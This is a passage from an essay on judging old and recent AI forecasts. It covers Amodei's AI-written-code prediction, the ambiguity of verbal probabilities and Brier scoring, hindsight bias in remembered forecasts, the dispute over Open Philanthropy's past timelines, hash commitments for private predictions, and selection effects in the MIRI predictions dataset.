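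But Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. His introductory phrase, "What we are finding", suggests Anthropic's own experience, while "a world" suggests everyone's. Fortune (2025) took the wider meaning that week, reporting that AI would write 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption on the article replaced the "may" in his twelve-month forecast with "will". He also didn't say how to count the code, for example whether to include scripts that programmers run once and delete, or only code that they *merge*, which means adding it to the shared codebase that colleagues use and build on.

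In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after the remark, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) charitably took the remark to be about Anthropic alone. He counted the kind of code that employees might otherwise have written, probably measured by what they merged, and excluded one-off scripts and code that AI systems generate during training. From public statements and private conversations with employees, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and about 90% on a minority of teams. If all code that was at all useful counted, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

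Amodei later moved between these readings. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90 percent" of Anthropic's code, a range in which only the top figure matches the prediction. In an interview with Marc Benioff soon afterwards, he said that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. In February 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he had predicted AI would write 90% of the *lines* of code, that this had happened "at least at some places", and that it was a very weak criterion. He also said he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, but he had made it eleven months earlier.

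The best figure for Anthropic comes from the company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had been including scripts and experimental code when they publicly estimated 90% or more. The merged figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. It is also self-reported, by a company that sells Claude as a coding tool. But it supports Greenblatt's view that the answer depends on whether one counts scripts, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI was already writing 90% of merged code across the company eight months earlier.

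In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported claims by engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI that AI was writing 100% of the code. An engineer can truthfully say this about their own work even when the company average is much lower.

For the wider industry, the closest match to the deadlines is a series of surveys by DX, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work. The surveys ask developers how much of their merged code AI generated without major human rewriting. *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report*, which covers 266 companies, gives 22% for the last quarter of 2025, and *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* gives 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026. *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* then gives 52.7%, though it has different figures for the two earlier quarters, 24% and 34%. *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, also from DX, warns that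 developers may overstate their use of AI to look good, or understate it if the software works on its own. Neither error is likely to be large enough to produce these figures if the true share were 90%.

Other measures vary widely with what they count:

- *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-generated functions, which are small units of code, in public Python projects. By the end of 2024, before Amodei spoke, the share was about 29–30% for contributors in the United States, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026).
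- *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counted only changes that carried an explicit AI label, in 5,682 widely used open-source projects, and found 5.32% in July 2026.
- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of proposed changes to open-source AI projects, in data running to mid-2026.

Much AI use leaves no mark, so the counts of labels and traces are minimums and can't show on their own that the prediction failed. Some large companies were also well above the average. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in 2026, according to an article cited in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026).

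| Reading | Nearest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of merged lines on some Anthropic teams by September 2025 | Greenblatt: a minority of teams in October 2025 | Probably true |
| 90% of all useful code at Anthropic, scripts included, by September 2025 | Greenblatt: closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly true |
| 90% of merged lines at Anthropic by September 2025 | Greenblatt: about 50% | Probably false |
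| 90% of merged code in the industry by September 2025 | DX: 22% in the last quarter of 2025 | False |
| Essentially all merged lines at Anthropic by March 2026 | Anthropic: over 80% in May 2026 | Probably false |
| Essentially all merged code in the industry by March 2026 | DX: 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026 | False |

The two readings that make the prediction most accurate are also the least natural. One requires only a few teams to reach the target, which almost any company could have managed. The other counts scripts that somebody ran once and threw away, which few people would include. On the more ordinary readings, Amodei was wrong about the dates, though how wrong depends on the scope. At Anthropic he seems to have been early by roughly a year or less, a small error by the standards of AI forecasting. Across the industry, the share was barely past half by the middle of 2026.

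Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, scored the prediction "False in the relevant sense" and gave the number of lines as an example of an irrelevant metric. One good reason to dislike the metric is that AI's share of the code can rise without programmers writing any less. If a firm's programmers keep writing 100 lines a day and use AI to generate another 900 lines of tests and small tools, AI writes 90% of the code. Anthropic's figures are consistent with something similar. The company reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the total daily output in 2024.

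This makes the prediction less important than it sounded, but not false. Amodei predicted a share of code, and lines are the obvious way to measure an amount of code. An evaluator who substitutes a better measure of productivity is scoring a prediction Amodei didn't make.

### The numbers people attach to words

Amodei's "may" raises a separate problem, because scoring a forecast requires a probability. His Brier penalty for the failed twelve-month forecast is only 0.09 if he meant 30%, but 0.36 if he meant 60%.

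Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described the classic case in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his staff had written that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, so they had not agreed on whether an attack was likely.

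Kent proposed fixed meanings for words like "probable", which would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Several institutions later adopted scales like this, but the scales differ. "Likely" means 55–80% for American intelligence analysts and at least 66% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). An evaluator therefore can't take a scale from one field and apply it to a speaker from another.

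Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers use it either. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave sentences from IPCC reports to thousands of people in 24 countries and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Readers tended to choose numbers closer to 50% than the official definitions. Their answers were closer to those definitions when the sentence included the numerical range next to the word. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin (2018) asked about 1,700 people online to put numbers on common phrases. Answers for "real possibility" ranged from roughly 20% to 80%, about as wide a spread as among Kent's colleagues.

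Thomas Wallsten and colleagues also showed in 1986 that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes an event they already consider common. So the same "likely" may mean 80% to a reader who expects rapid progress in AI and 60% to a sceptic.

It is therefore better to score a range of probabilities than a single number. If an expert called something "probable" and it didn't happen, Kent's range of 63–87% gives a penalty between 0.40 and 0.76. Hinton's "completely obvious" sounds like at least 95%, and at 95% the penalty for missing the five-year deadline is 0.90. But he immediately added that it might take ten years, so he may have meant something like 60% for five years and 95% for ten, which would reduce the five-year penalty to 0.36. For Amodei's 90% forecast, Greenblatt suggested a probability of about 65% for six months, because someone who says "three to six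 months" probably has a midpoint of about four and a half in mind. At 65%, the penalty is 0.42 if the forecast failed and 0.12 if it came true.

### Fixing the readings before checking the outcome

An evaluator who already knows what happened can nearly always find a reading of a vague remark that gives the verdict they expected. They can do this honestly, because one meaning starts to look obvious once they know the outcome. The remedy is to write down the possible readings, and the evidence that would settle each one, before checking what happened.

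A date alone isn't enough to make a vague prediction checkable. In March 2025, the Daring Fireball blogger put Amodei's prediction about AI-written code in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. His follow-up, *Claim Chowder* (2026), concluded that Amodei had been wrong only in making it sound too simple, since AI might well be generating 90% of all the lines of code written that day, but it offered no measurement. The Information had asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the prediction after six months, and the chatbot gave it an F, assuming it covered all code everywhere. Neither publication decided in advance whose code would count, so their verdicts can't be compared.

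One person who writes down a reading in advance may still have misunderstood the speaker, and nobody would notice. If several raters each interpret the full passage independently, their disagreement gives some idea of how ambiguous the remark was. Raters in large scoring projects disagree often enough that the disagreement is worth measuring.

Suppose three raters who don't know the outcome each divide 100 points among four readings of Amodei's six-month forecast, according to how likely they think it is that he meant each one:

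| Reading | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Anthropic teams | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All useful code at Anthropic | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Merged code in the industry | 50 | 20 | 40 |

Somebody else then checks the outcomes. If the forecast came true on the readings about some teams and about all useful code, and failed on the other two, the raters' points imply a 10%, 40% and 30% chance that what Amodei meant came true. The average is about 27%. With his confidence at 65%, the expected Brier score is

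0.27 × (1 − 0.65)² + 0.73 × 0.65² ≈ 0.34.

The evaluator should publish the three separate figures along with the average, because raters who were certain of opposite things could also average 27%.

It is hard to find raters who don't know how a famous prediction turned out. Removing the speaker's name and mixing the remark with obscure ones from the same period both help a little. It is better to collect readings while the outcome is still open, as the reader who set a November 2026 test for Hinton did. Asking the speaker is better still, because the speaker can say in one sentence whether "the code" means Anthropic's or everybody's, and has much less reason to favour one answer before the outcome is known.

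## Can memories and panel remarks stand in for a written record?

When an expert left no written forecast, later writers often rely on someone's memory of the expert's views or on what the expert said in a discussion. Memories are usually the weaker evidence because hindsight bias can distort them.

### How memory changes a forecast

Psychologists began to measure this bias with Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen*, a 1974 technical report that became a journal article in 1975. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probabilities of various events on the trips, such as a meeting with Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb (both examples are from Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*). The researchers didn't mention that a memory test would follow. After the trips, they asked the same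 people to recall or reconstruct their original estimates as accurately as possible, and then to say which events they thought had happened.

Among people who recalled their estimates three to six months after making them, 84% remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, according to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Some who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely later recalled thinking it likely, according to a review by Bernstein and colleagues (2016). An evaluator can't use the 84% to decide how far to correct a remembered probability, because it measures how many people showed the bias, not how large their errors were.

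Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found hindsight bias again when people recalled their own earlier judgements. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that participants' recalled expectations shifted about 7 points towards the outcome on the study's scale. Yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it than they had before. So people can admit that an outcome surprised them and still misremember what they had expected.

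People can make this error without wanting to look good. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* describes the evidence for such motives as generally weak and gives two other explanations. Knowing the outcome may damage the original memory or make it harder to retrieve. Or people may have forgotten their estimate and reconstruct it by starting from the outcome and adjusting too little.

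These experiments tested ordinary people over short periods, whereas AI researchers have often recalled their views after decades. But the direction of the bias still helps in judging what experts remember. If an expert remembers being wrong, the original forecast was probably at least as wrong as they remember. A memory of having been right, or sensibly cautious, is weak evidence because hindsight bias could have produced it.

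### What John McCarthy expected

McCarthy's early expectations are a good test of what memories can add, because nobody has found a dated forecast from him before 1977. Three of the five pieces of evidence in Muehlhauser's history date from long after the period they describe.

| Recorded | Period described | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1961 | He thought John Pierce's view of computers far too static | Panel transcript |
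| 1977 | 1977 | AI would take "five to 500 years" | Press quotation |
| 1988 | 1963 | He founded Stanford's AI project to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade | Hans Moravec |
| 1997 | About 1970 | Minsky shared McCarthy's caution | Minsky |
| 2006 | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop fell short because AI was harder than he had thought | McCarthy, as reported by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson |

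Moravec's account is the only one that gives a number of years for McCarthy's early views. He wrote it 25 years after the event, and since he was a teenager in 1963, he presumably learned of the goal from others. A goal is also different from a forecast, because the founder of a laboratory may aim for something in ten years while privately giving it a one-in-five chance. Moravec called the goal "then-plausible", but this was his own judgement about what had seemed reasonable in 1963.

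In the 2006 reminiscence, McCarthy gives no number of years but admits an error, so the early optimism he recalls is unlikely to be a product of hindsight bias. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's expectations in the earliest years resembled Simon's and Minsky's. The evidence supports that guess, particularly since McCarthy argued on their side in 1961, but it isn't enough to show that he made a ten-year forecast that failed.

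The 1977 remark doesn't contradict this, because McCarthy could have changed his mind. Most of the histories Muehlhauser read agree that AI researchers had begun to realise how hard the problem was by the early to mid-1970s. The rest of the remark helps to explain its very wide range. McCarthy said the field needed "conceptual breakthroughs", and specifically 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first. In other words, he thought the field lacked ideas more than money or labour, and nobody can predict when an idea will arrive.

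In the interview published in 1997 in which he disowned the *Life* quotation, Minsky said that at the time he had believed in "realism", as summed up by McCarthy's comment that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to 400 years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981. By then it was clear that the optimists of the 1960s had been wrong, so if Minsky's memory had changed, it had changed in the direction that hindsight bias predicts.

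His claim is also hard to test, because a range of four to 400 years is compatible with almost any outcome. If the probability is spread evenly across those years, the chance of success within 30 years is about 7%. If it is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 4 to 40 years is as likely as 40 to 400, the chance is about 44%. Even 44% is far below the confidence he expressed in 1967 that a generation would be enough. So either he became much more cautious between 1967 and 1970, or in 1997 he was remembering a view he adopted later. The second seems more likely, although Muehlhauser says only that he can't be sure.

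### What a panel transcript preserves

The 1961 discussion has none of these memory problems, because someone recorded it at the time. John Pierce opened by admitting that he was no expert on computers, then described the limitations of early AI programs. McCarthy accepted what Pierce said about present uses of computers but called his general picture "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy's points one by one.

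An exchange like this shows where people stood relative to each other, on the same subject and with the same information. Claude Shannon placed himself "a little left of center" on Ed Moore's chart, towards those who thought machines were close to thinking, and put Pierce near dead centre. A reader can rank at least some of the speakers, since McCarthy was more optimistic than Pierce and Shannon was slightly more optimistic than Pierce. Separate press quotations would not support that ranking as well, because each speaker would have been answering a different question.

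The transcript also preserves hedges. Minsky said the IBM 704 could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, but he began with "Although I doubt it". A reporter could easily have dropped those words and turned a remote possibility into a forecast.

The speakers gave no probabilities and hardly any dates. When Pierce asked how long he would have to wait for Minsky to win his bets, he added that people like to talk about future things that nobody can prove will not happen. Muehlhauser quotes no reply from Minsky. One of the few datable predictions came from Shannon, who said it was almost certain that within a decade components would shrink as dramatically as they had when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This was a good forecast, but about hardware. On machine intelligence, he said only that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type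 of computer, and that the hardware would probably be available if somebody solved the theoretical problem in the next few years.

People on a panel also don't necessarily give their considered views. McCarthy was trying to change Pierce's mind, and Pierce ended with a joke about a NASA official whose plan had each step "based on the next". Shannon's remarks can be compared with an article he wrote on the same subject two years later. In it, he expected remarkable advances over the next ten or twenty years in heuristic programming, which relies on rules of thumb. He didn't expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells in the next decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He thought machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The article is consistent with what he said on the panel but commits him to much more, so it is the better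 source for his track record.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

Memories and written records conflicted in a recent argument about Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Muehlhauser wrote his history. On 20 December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked people in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) to correct his account of what Open Philanthropy had believed. He claimed that as late as 2020 its position centred on a median estimate of about 30 years until *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly human-level AI, and on a chance of 10% or less that AI would ruin humanity. He thought these beliefs were wrong, had controlled its funding, and had crowded out better ones. He said much the same about people in Oxford's effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

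Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Merely tolerating internal disagreement wouldn't count. Several people with inside knowledge replied, there and in the LessWrong discussion of the same post, and their evidence varies greatly in quality.

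**Published reports.** The central document is *Bio Anchors*, a 2020 draft by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much computing power AI would need by comparing it with biological processes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the draft gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra wrote that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. But Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the organisation's work on AI risk, gave similar figures in 2021: at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. His median was later than Cotra's, which supports Yudkowsky's memory that leaders who dissented tended to expect longer timelines.

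These dates are for transformative AI. As Matthew Barnett pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky, Cotra defined that as software with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, which she took to mean that the world economy would grow by 20–30% a year. A machine could match human intellect some years before that happened. Yudkowsky treated her median as one for AGI, which probably makes it look later than it was.

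Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's timelines and a colleague's risk estimate of about 5% represented the organisation's views and would affect his institute's chances of funding. But Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, recalled in the LessWrong discussion that many of its staff had median timelines below 30 years and put the risk above 10%. A third person, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, remembered asking about its beliefs and getting no answer, because its staff didn't want grantees to adapt their opinions to match.

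All three memories could be accurate, since different staff may have behaved differently. The most useful concession came from the third person, who defended Open Philanthropy's record but agreed that, if one had to ascribe beliefs to it around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and about a 10% chance of ruin. He had no obvious motive to concede this, and he said he had some inside knowledge.

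Hindsight bias may distort memories of AI forecasts even though nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive. In the Nixon study, the researchers sorted events by what participants believed had happened, which suggests that a strong belief about the outcome may be enough to shift a memory. Many people in this debate now expect AI sooner than they did in 2020. Karnofsky, for instance, now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%. People whose timelines have shortened may remember their own and their colleagues' earlier timelines as shorter than they were.

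One commenter remembered a private event in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked for secrecy, because they feared that publicity would convince people that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. The commenter could not name anyone or give details, so nobody else can check the story. Even if it is accurate, it supports both sides, because it suggests that people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously and that they chose not to promote them publicly. The latter was half of Yudkowsky's complaint.

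In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Open Philanthropy published a report by Tom Davidson that implied considerably shorter timelines than Cotra's. Somebody who had helped to build the model said that its basic structure and argument had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021, and that the report was essentially ready well before ChatGPT. This is also a recollection, but it is much better evidence than the story of the 2018 talk, because the witness worked on the model, gave a date, and described a file whose edit history could confirm the date. It shows that Open Philanthropy was paying for work that pointed towards shorter timelines before ChatGPT, when such views were less respectable, but not that this work influenced any grants.

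The clearest correction of a memory came from a written exercise. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled his colleague Toby Ord's 2017 median forecast for AGI as 15 years away. Ord then looked up the results of an exercise he had run that year at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight people separately drew probability curves for when AGI would arrive. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord's own was 2034, or 17 years away, so MacAskill's memory was off by only two years.

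Six of the eight medians were less than 30 years away, which is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford timelines. But Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI was 10%, exactly the limit Yudkowsky had set. The exercise also concerned a research institute, not Open Philanthropy.

A written record settled another point in the thread within a few comments. Somebody quoted Karnofsky as having little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Another commenter objected that the post was from December 2022, after ChatGPT's release. But the December post was quoting one from August, so the statement did count as early. In contrast, a commenter who had heard that Dario Amodei once predicted AGI by 2024 said that he couldn't find a source and might be misremembering. A claim like that shouldn't be added to anyone's record until somebody finds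 a source.

Yudkowsky's own forecasts have similar gaps. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and in December 2022 he tweeted that a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. One commenter inferred a median of 2028–2030 but acknowledged that both remarks were partly jokes. Yudkowsky replied that his real answer to Cotra had been that neither of them knew, but that her timelines were too long if he had to name a direction. He may well prove right about the direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that AGI in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and Cotra herself had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. But a direction and two half-serious remarks are a poor substitute for the probabilities that Cotra and Karnofsky published, and are much harder to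 prove wrong.

### What it means for an organisation to believe something

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "Open Philanthropy believed" means. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that "no single institutional view exists". An outsider could still reasonably look for one in the organisation's publications, the opinions of its staff or leaders, or the grants it made, though these may point to different views.

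Yudkowsky was roughly right about publications and leaders' stated medians. The opinions of other staff are harder to establish because, for all but a few named people, the evidence is what colleagues remember. Averaging those opinions wouldn't necessarily help, since a junior employee's view may have had no effect.

Grants seem more objective, and Open Philanthropy's defenders relied on them heavily. Shlegeris thought most of its AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and said this was important to giving the subject such high priority. Karnofsky added that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained.

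But grants are poor evidence of a probability. Suppose a funder must choose between two projects. One does 15 units of good if AI comes within 20 years and none otherwise, perhaps because few other people are preparing for that case. The other does one unit if AI comes later. If *p* is the chance that AI comes within 20 years, the first project is better whenever

15*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/16, or about 6%.

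A funder who thinks the chance of early AI is 10% will choose the same project as one who thinks it is 50%. Open Philanthropy's grants therefore show that it took early AI seriously, but not that it expected early AI.

Yudkowsky would not accept this as a defence. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within a week while others are calling people to the lifeboats. He objected partly because respectable-looking estimates made the danger seem less urgent to everyone else. Karnofsky answered that a 10–50% chance by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action and already seemed bold compared with what most people assumed. He also argued that people can make good decisions from mediocre predictions, so getting the dates wrong doesn't show that the grants were mistaken.

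The most defensible record of Open Philanthropy's predictions would attribute each forecast to the person who made it, and list Cotra's 2052 and Karnofsky's 2060 as medians for transformative AI. It could add that a well-informed defender accepted "about 30 years" as a fair summary for 2020. That long timelines controlled the funding is a separate causal claim, and the evidence so far is mostly against its strongest form. Settling it would require internal documents that explain why the organisation made or rejected particular grants.

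### How to prove a private prediction later

The commenters in this dispute repeatedly encountered beliefs that people had once held privately but could no longer prove they had held. In response to the story about the 2018 talk, one commenter wished that people would "more often publish hashes of their beliefs they can't publish". A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. One widely used method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. As far as anyone knows, finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible.

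Somebody at the 2018 talk could have used one like this:

1. Write down the prediction in a form that anyone could score.
2. Add a long string of random characters to the text.
3. Calculate the hash and post it somewhere public that records the date, while keeping the text secret.
4. Years later, publish the exact text, including the random characters. Anyone can then calculate its hash and check that it matches the one posted in 2018.

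The random characters prevent people from guessing the secret. Without them, a reader who suspected that the text was "My median for AGI is" followed by a year could use a computer to calculate the hashes for all 82 years from 2019 to 2100 in a tiny fraction of a second. Adding 32 random hexadecimal characters (the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f) creates about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each year.

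A matching hash proves that the text existed by the date of the post and that nobody has altered it since, so there is no need to rely on memory. In the essay *Hindsight bias*, Yudkowsky himself advised people to write their predictions down in advance, and a hash lets them do this even when the predictions have to stay secret. It would have suited the hosts of the 2018 talk, who were worried about how their views would affect other people, because readers can't tell from a hash what the prediction is.

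But a hash can't show whether the author believed the text or how many other predictions the author made. A dishonest forecaster could post three hashes, for medians of 2028, 2040 and 2060, and later reveal only the most accurate. The usual remedy is to number the hashes in a single public list and promise a date for revealing all of them, so that readers can count any that stay hidden. An organisation could do the same with its staff's forecasts each year, which would show how opinion was divided without requiring the organisation to settle on an official view.

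## Which predictions survive in the record, and whose are missing?

People who never published a prediction are missing from every collection of AI forecasts, and someone who published five may appear five times. A collection can therefore misrepresent what experts expected even if every entry is accurate. This distortion, called a *selection effect*, arises because people are more likely to make, keep or quote some predictions than others.

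Most studies of old AI timelines rely on the collection that Wang and Potter made for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Wang and Potter found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave some indication of when machines would match human intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in these 95 dates and checked whether experts' dates differed from other people's.

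Stuart Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year, meant to be the year by which the person thought human-level AI was as likely as not. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. If an entry summarised the views of several experts, he used the middle one. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about something less than human-level AI, or something far beyond it, because both kinds were rare and about equally common.

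He had to judge whether wording such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. "Within forty years" becomes 20 years if it is a range and 40 if it is a deadline. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes an edited version of the collection, points out that this method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

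Predicted dates 50 years apart were common, and seven were after 2100. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala classified 62 of the predictions as experts' and 33 as non-experts'. In that range were 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones. Graphs of the expert predictions, the non-expert predictions and the 15 predictions that had already failed looked almost identical. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that experts were better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive.

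They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate life expectancy for the people behind 55 predictions, and only 12 of these predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In the edited collection, AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a person's age and how far away they thought AI was (*r* = −0.017).

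The failed predictions were a poor comparison. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed only if it expected AI within 22 years, so the failures would have tended towards short horizons whatever habits forecasters had. The 95 predictions also included the 15 failures, so the graphs that the failures resembled were partly based on them.

### The error in the spreadsheet

The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at their prediction, and 62 entries were labeled "expert authority". This seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Kaj Sotala had coded the data, and after a misunderstanding between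 him and Armstrong, the paper treated these 62 entries as the expert predictions, so an AI researcher who gave an argument for a date counted as a non-expert.

I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who reported Minsky's disputed prediction of "three to eight years", was in the expert group, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was in the non-expert group.

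Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data. He thought three other reasons to distrust expert predictions of AI still stood: experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that people rarely become good at such tasks. In particular, people need prompt feedback to improve, and someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

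Wide disagreement shows that many individual predictions are badly wrong. If one expert says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one will be wrong by 25 years or more. But the middle of many such answers could still be informative, as AI Impacts pointed out in 2015.

After Grace found the error, Armstrong counted the predictions again, dividing the people who made them into four groups based on their work. One group, AGI researchers, worked specifically on machines with general intelligence.

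| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with a total of 58 predictions, with 13 from AGI researchers, 22 from other AI researchers, 15 from futurists and 8 from others. If these counts are right, the 13% in the last group is one prediction out of eight.

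The cluster remains in the recount, but it is weaker. In the original study, 36% of the predictions fell within a ten-year window, whereas in the recount the same share was spread over about 15 years. Among AI researchers who didn't work on AGI, predictions of more than 75 years were nearly as common as predictions in the cluster. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a later collection, found that most recent medians were 10 to 40 years away. That is a very wide range, and the post warns that forecasts may be similar partly because forecasters influence one another.

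One popular explanation for the cluster is that researchers choose dates about 20 years away, which are close enough to make their work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their careers. A selection effect could produce the same pattern even if nobody chose a convenient date, because people who expect AI in 60 years may see no reason to write about it.

### Whose forecasts the collection contains

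AI Impacts edited the collection by removing duplicates, survey summaries, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't really about human-level AI. It also removed some entries that earlier collectors seemed to have gathered in a biased way, and added a few predictions it knew of. This left 65 predictions. With Armstrong's dates, the median stayed at 2030 and the mean rose from 2040 to 2046. Editing couldn't add predictions from people nobody had looked for.

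Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions by source. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who had met in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, and 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three sources account for 46 of the 65 predictions, or 71%. Muehlhauser's page lists the rest as 29 "other", which would make a total of 75. The 29 is probably a misprint for 19, since he also gives the share from the three main sources as about 70%.

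Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But his interviews made up more than a third of the collection, and he asked nearly the same questions each time. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was active in the futurist group. Many of the forecasts MIRI's contractors found therefore came from circles close to MIRI. Muehlhauser thought people from the machine-learning community might have found a fairly different set, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in this one.

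The choice of social circle matters because the groups gave quite different dates. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median of 2031 for futurists, 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else. The medians for futurists and for everyone else come from only six predictions each. Even so, a search that found fewer futurists and AGI researchers would probably have produced a later overall median.

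These figures also contradict the original finding that experts and non-experts give similar dates. AI researchers expected AI later than futurists did but earlier than other outsiders. The figures don't show which group was more accurate.

### Why early dates are easier to find

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why the public record probably contains too many early dates. One is that people who expect AI in ten years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in a hundred, and publishers have more reason to print what they write. Another is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work". This tendency should add some very late dates to the record as well as very early ones.

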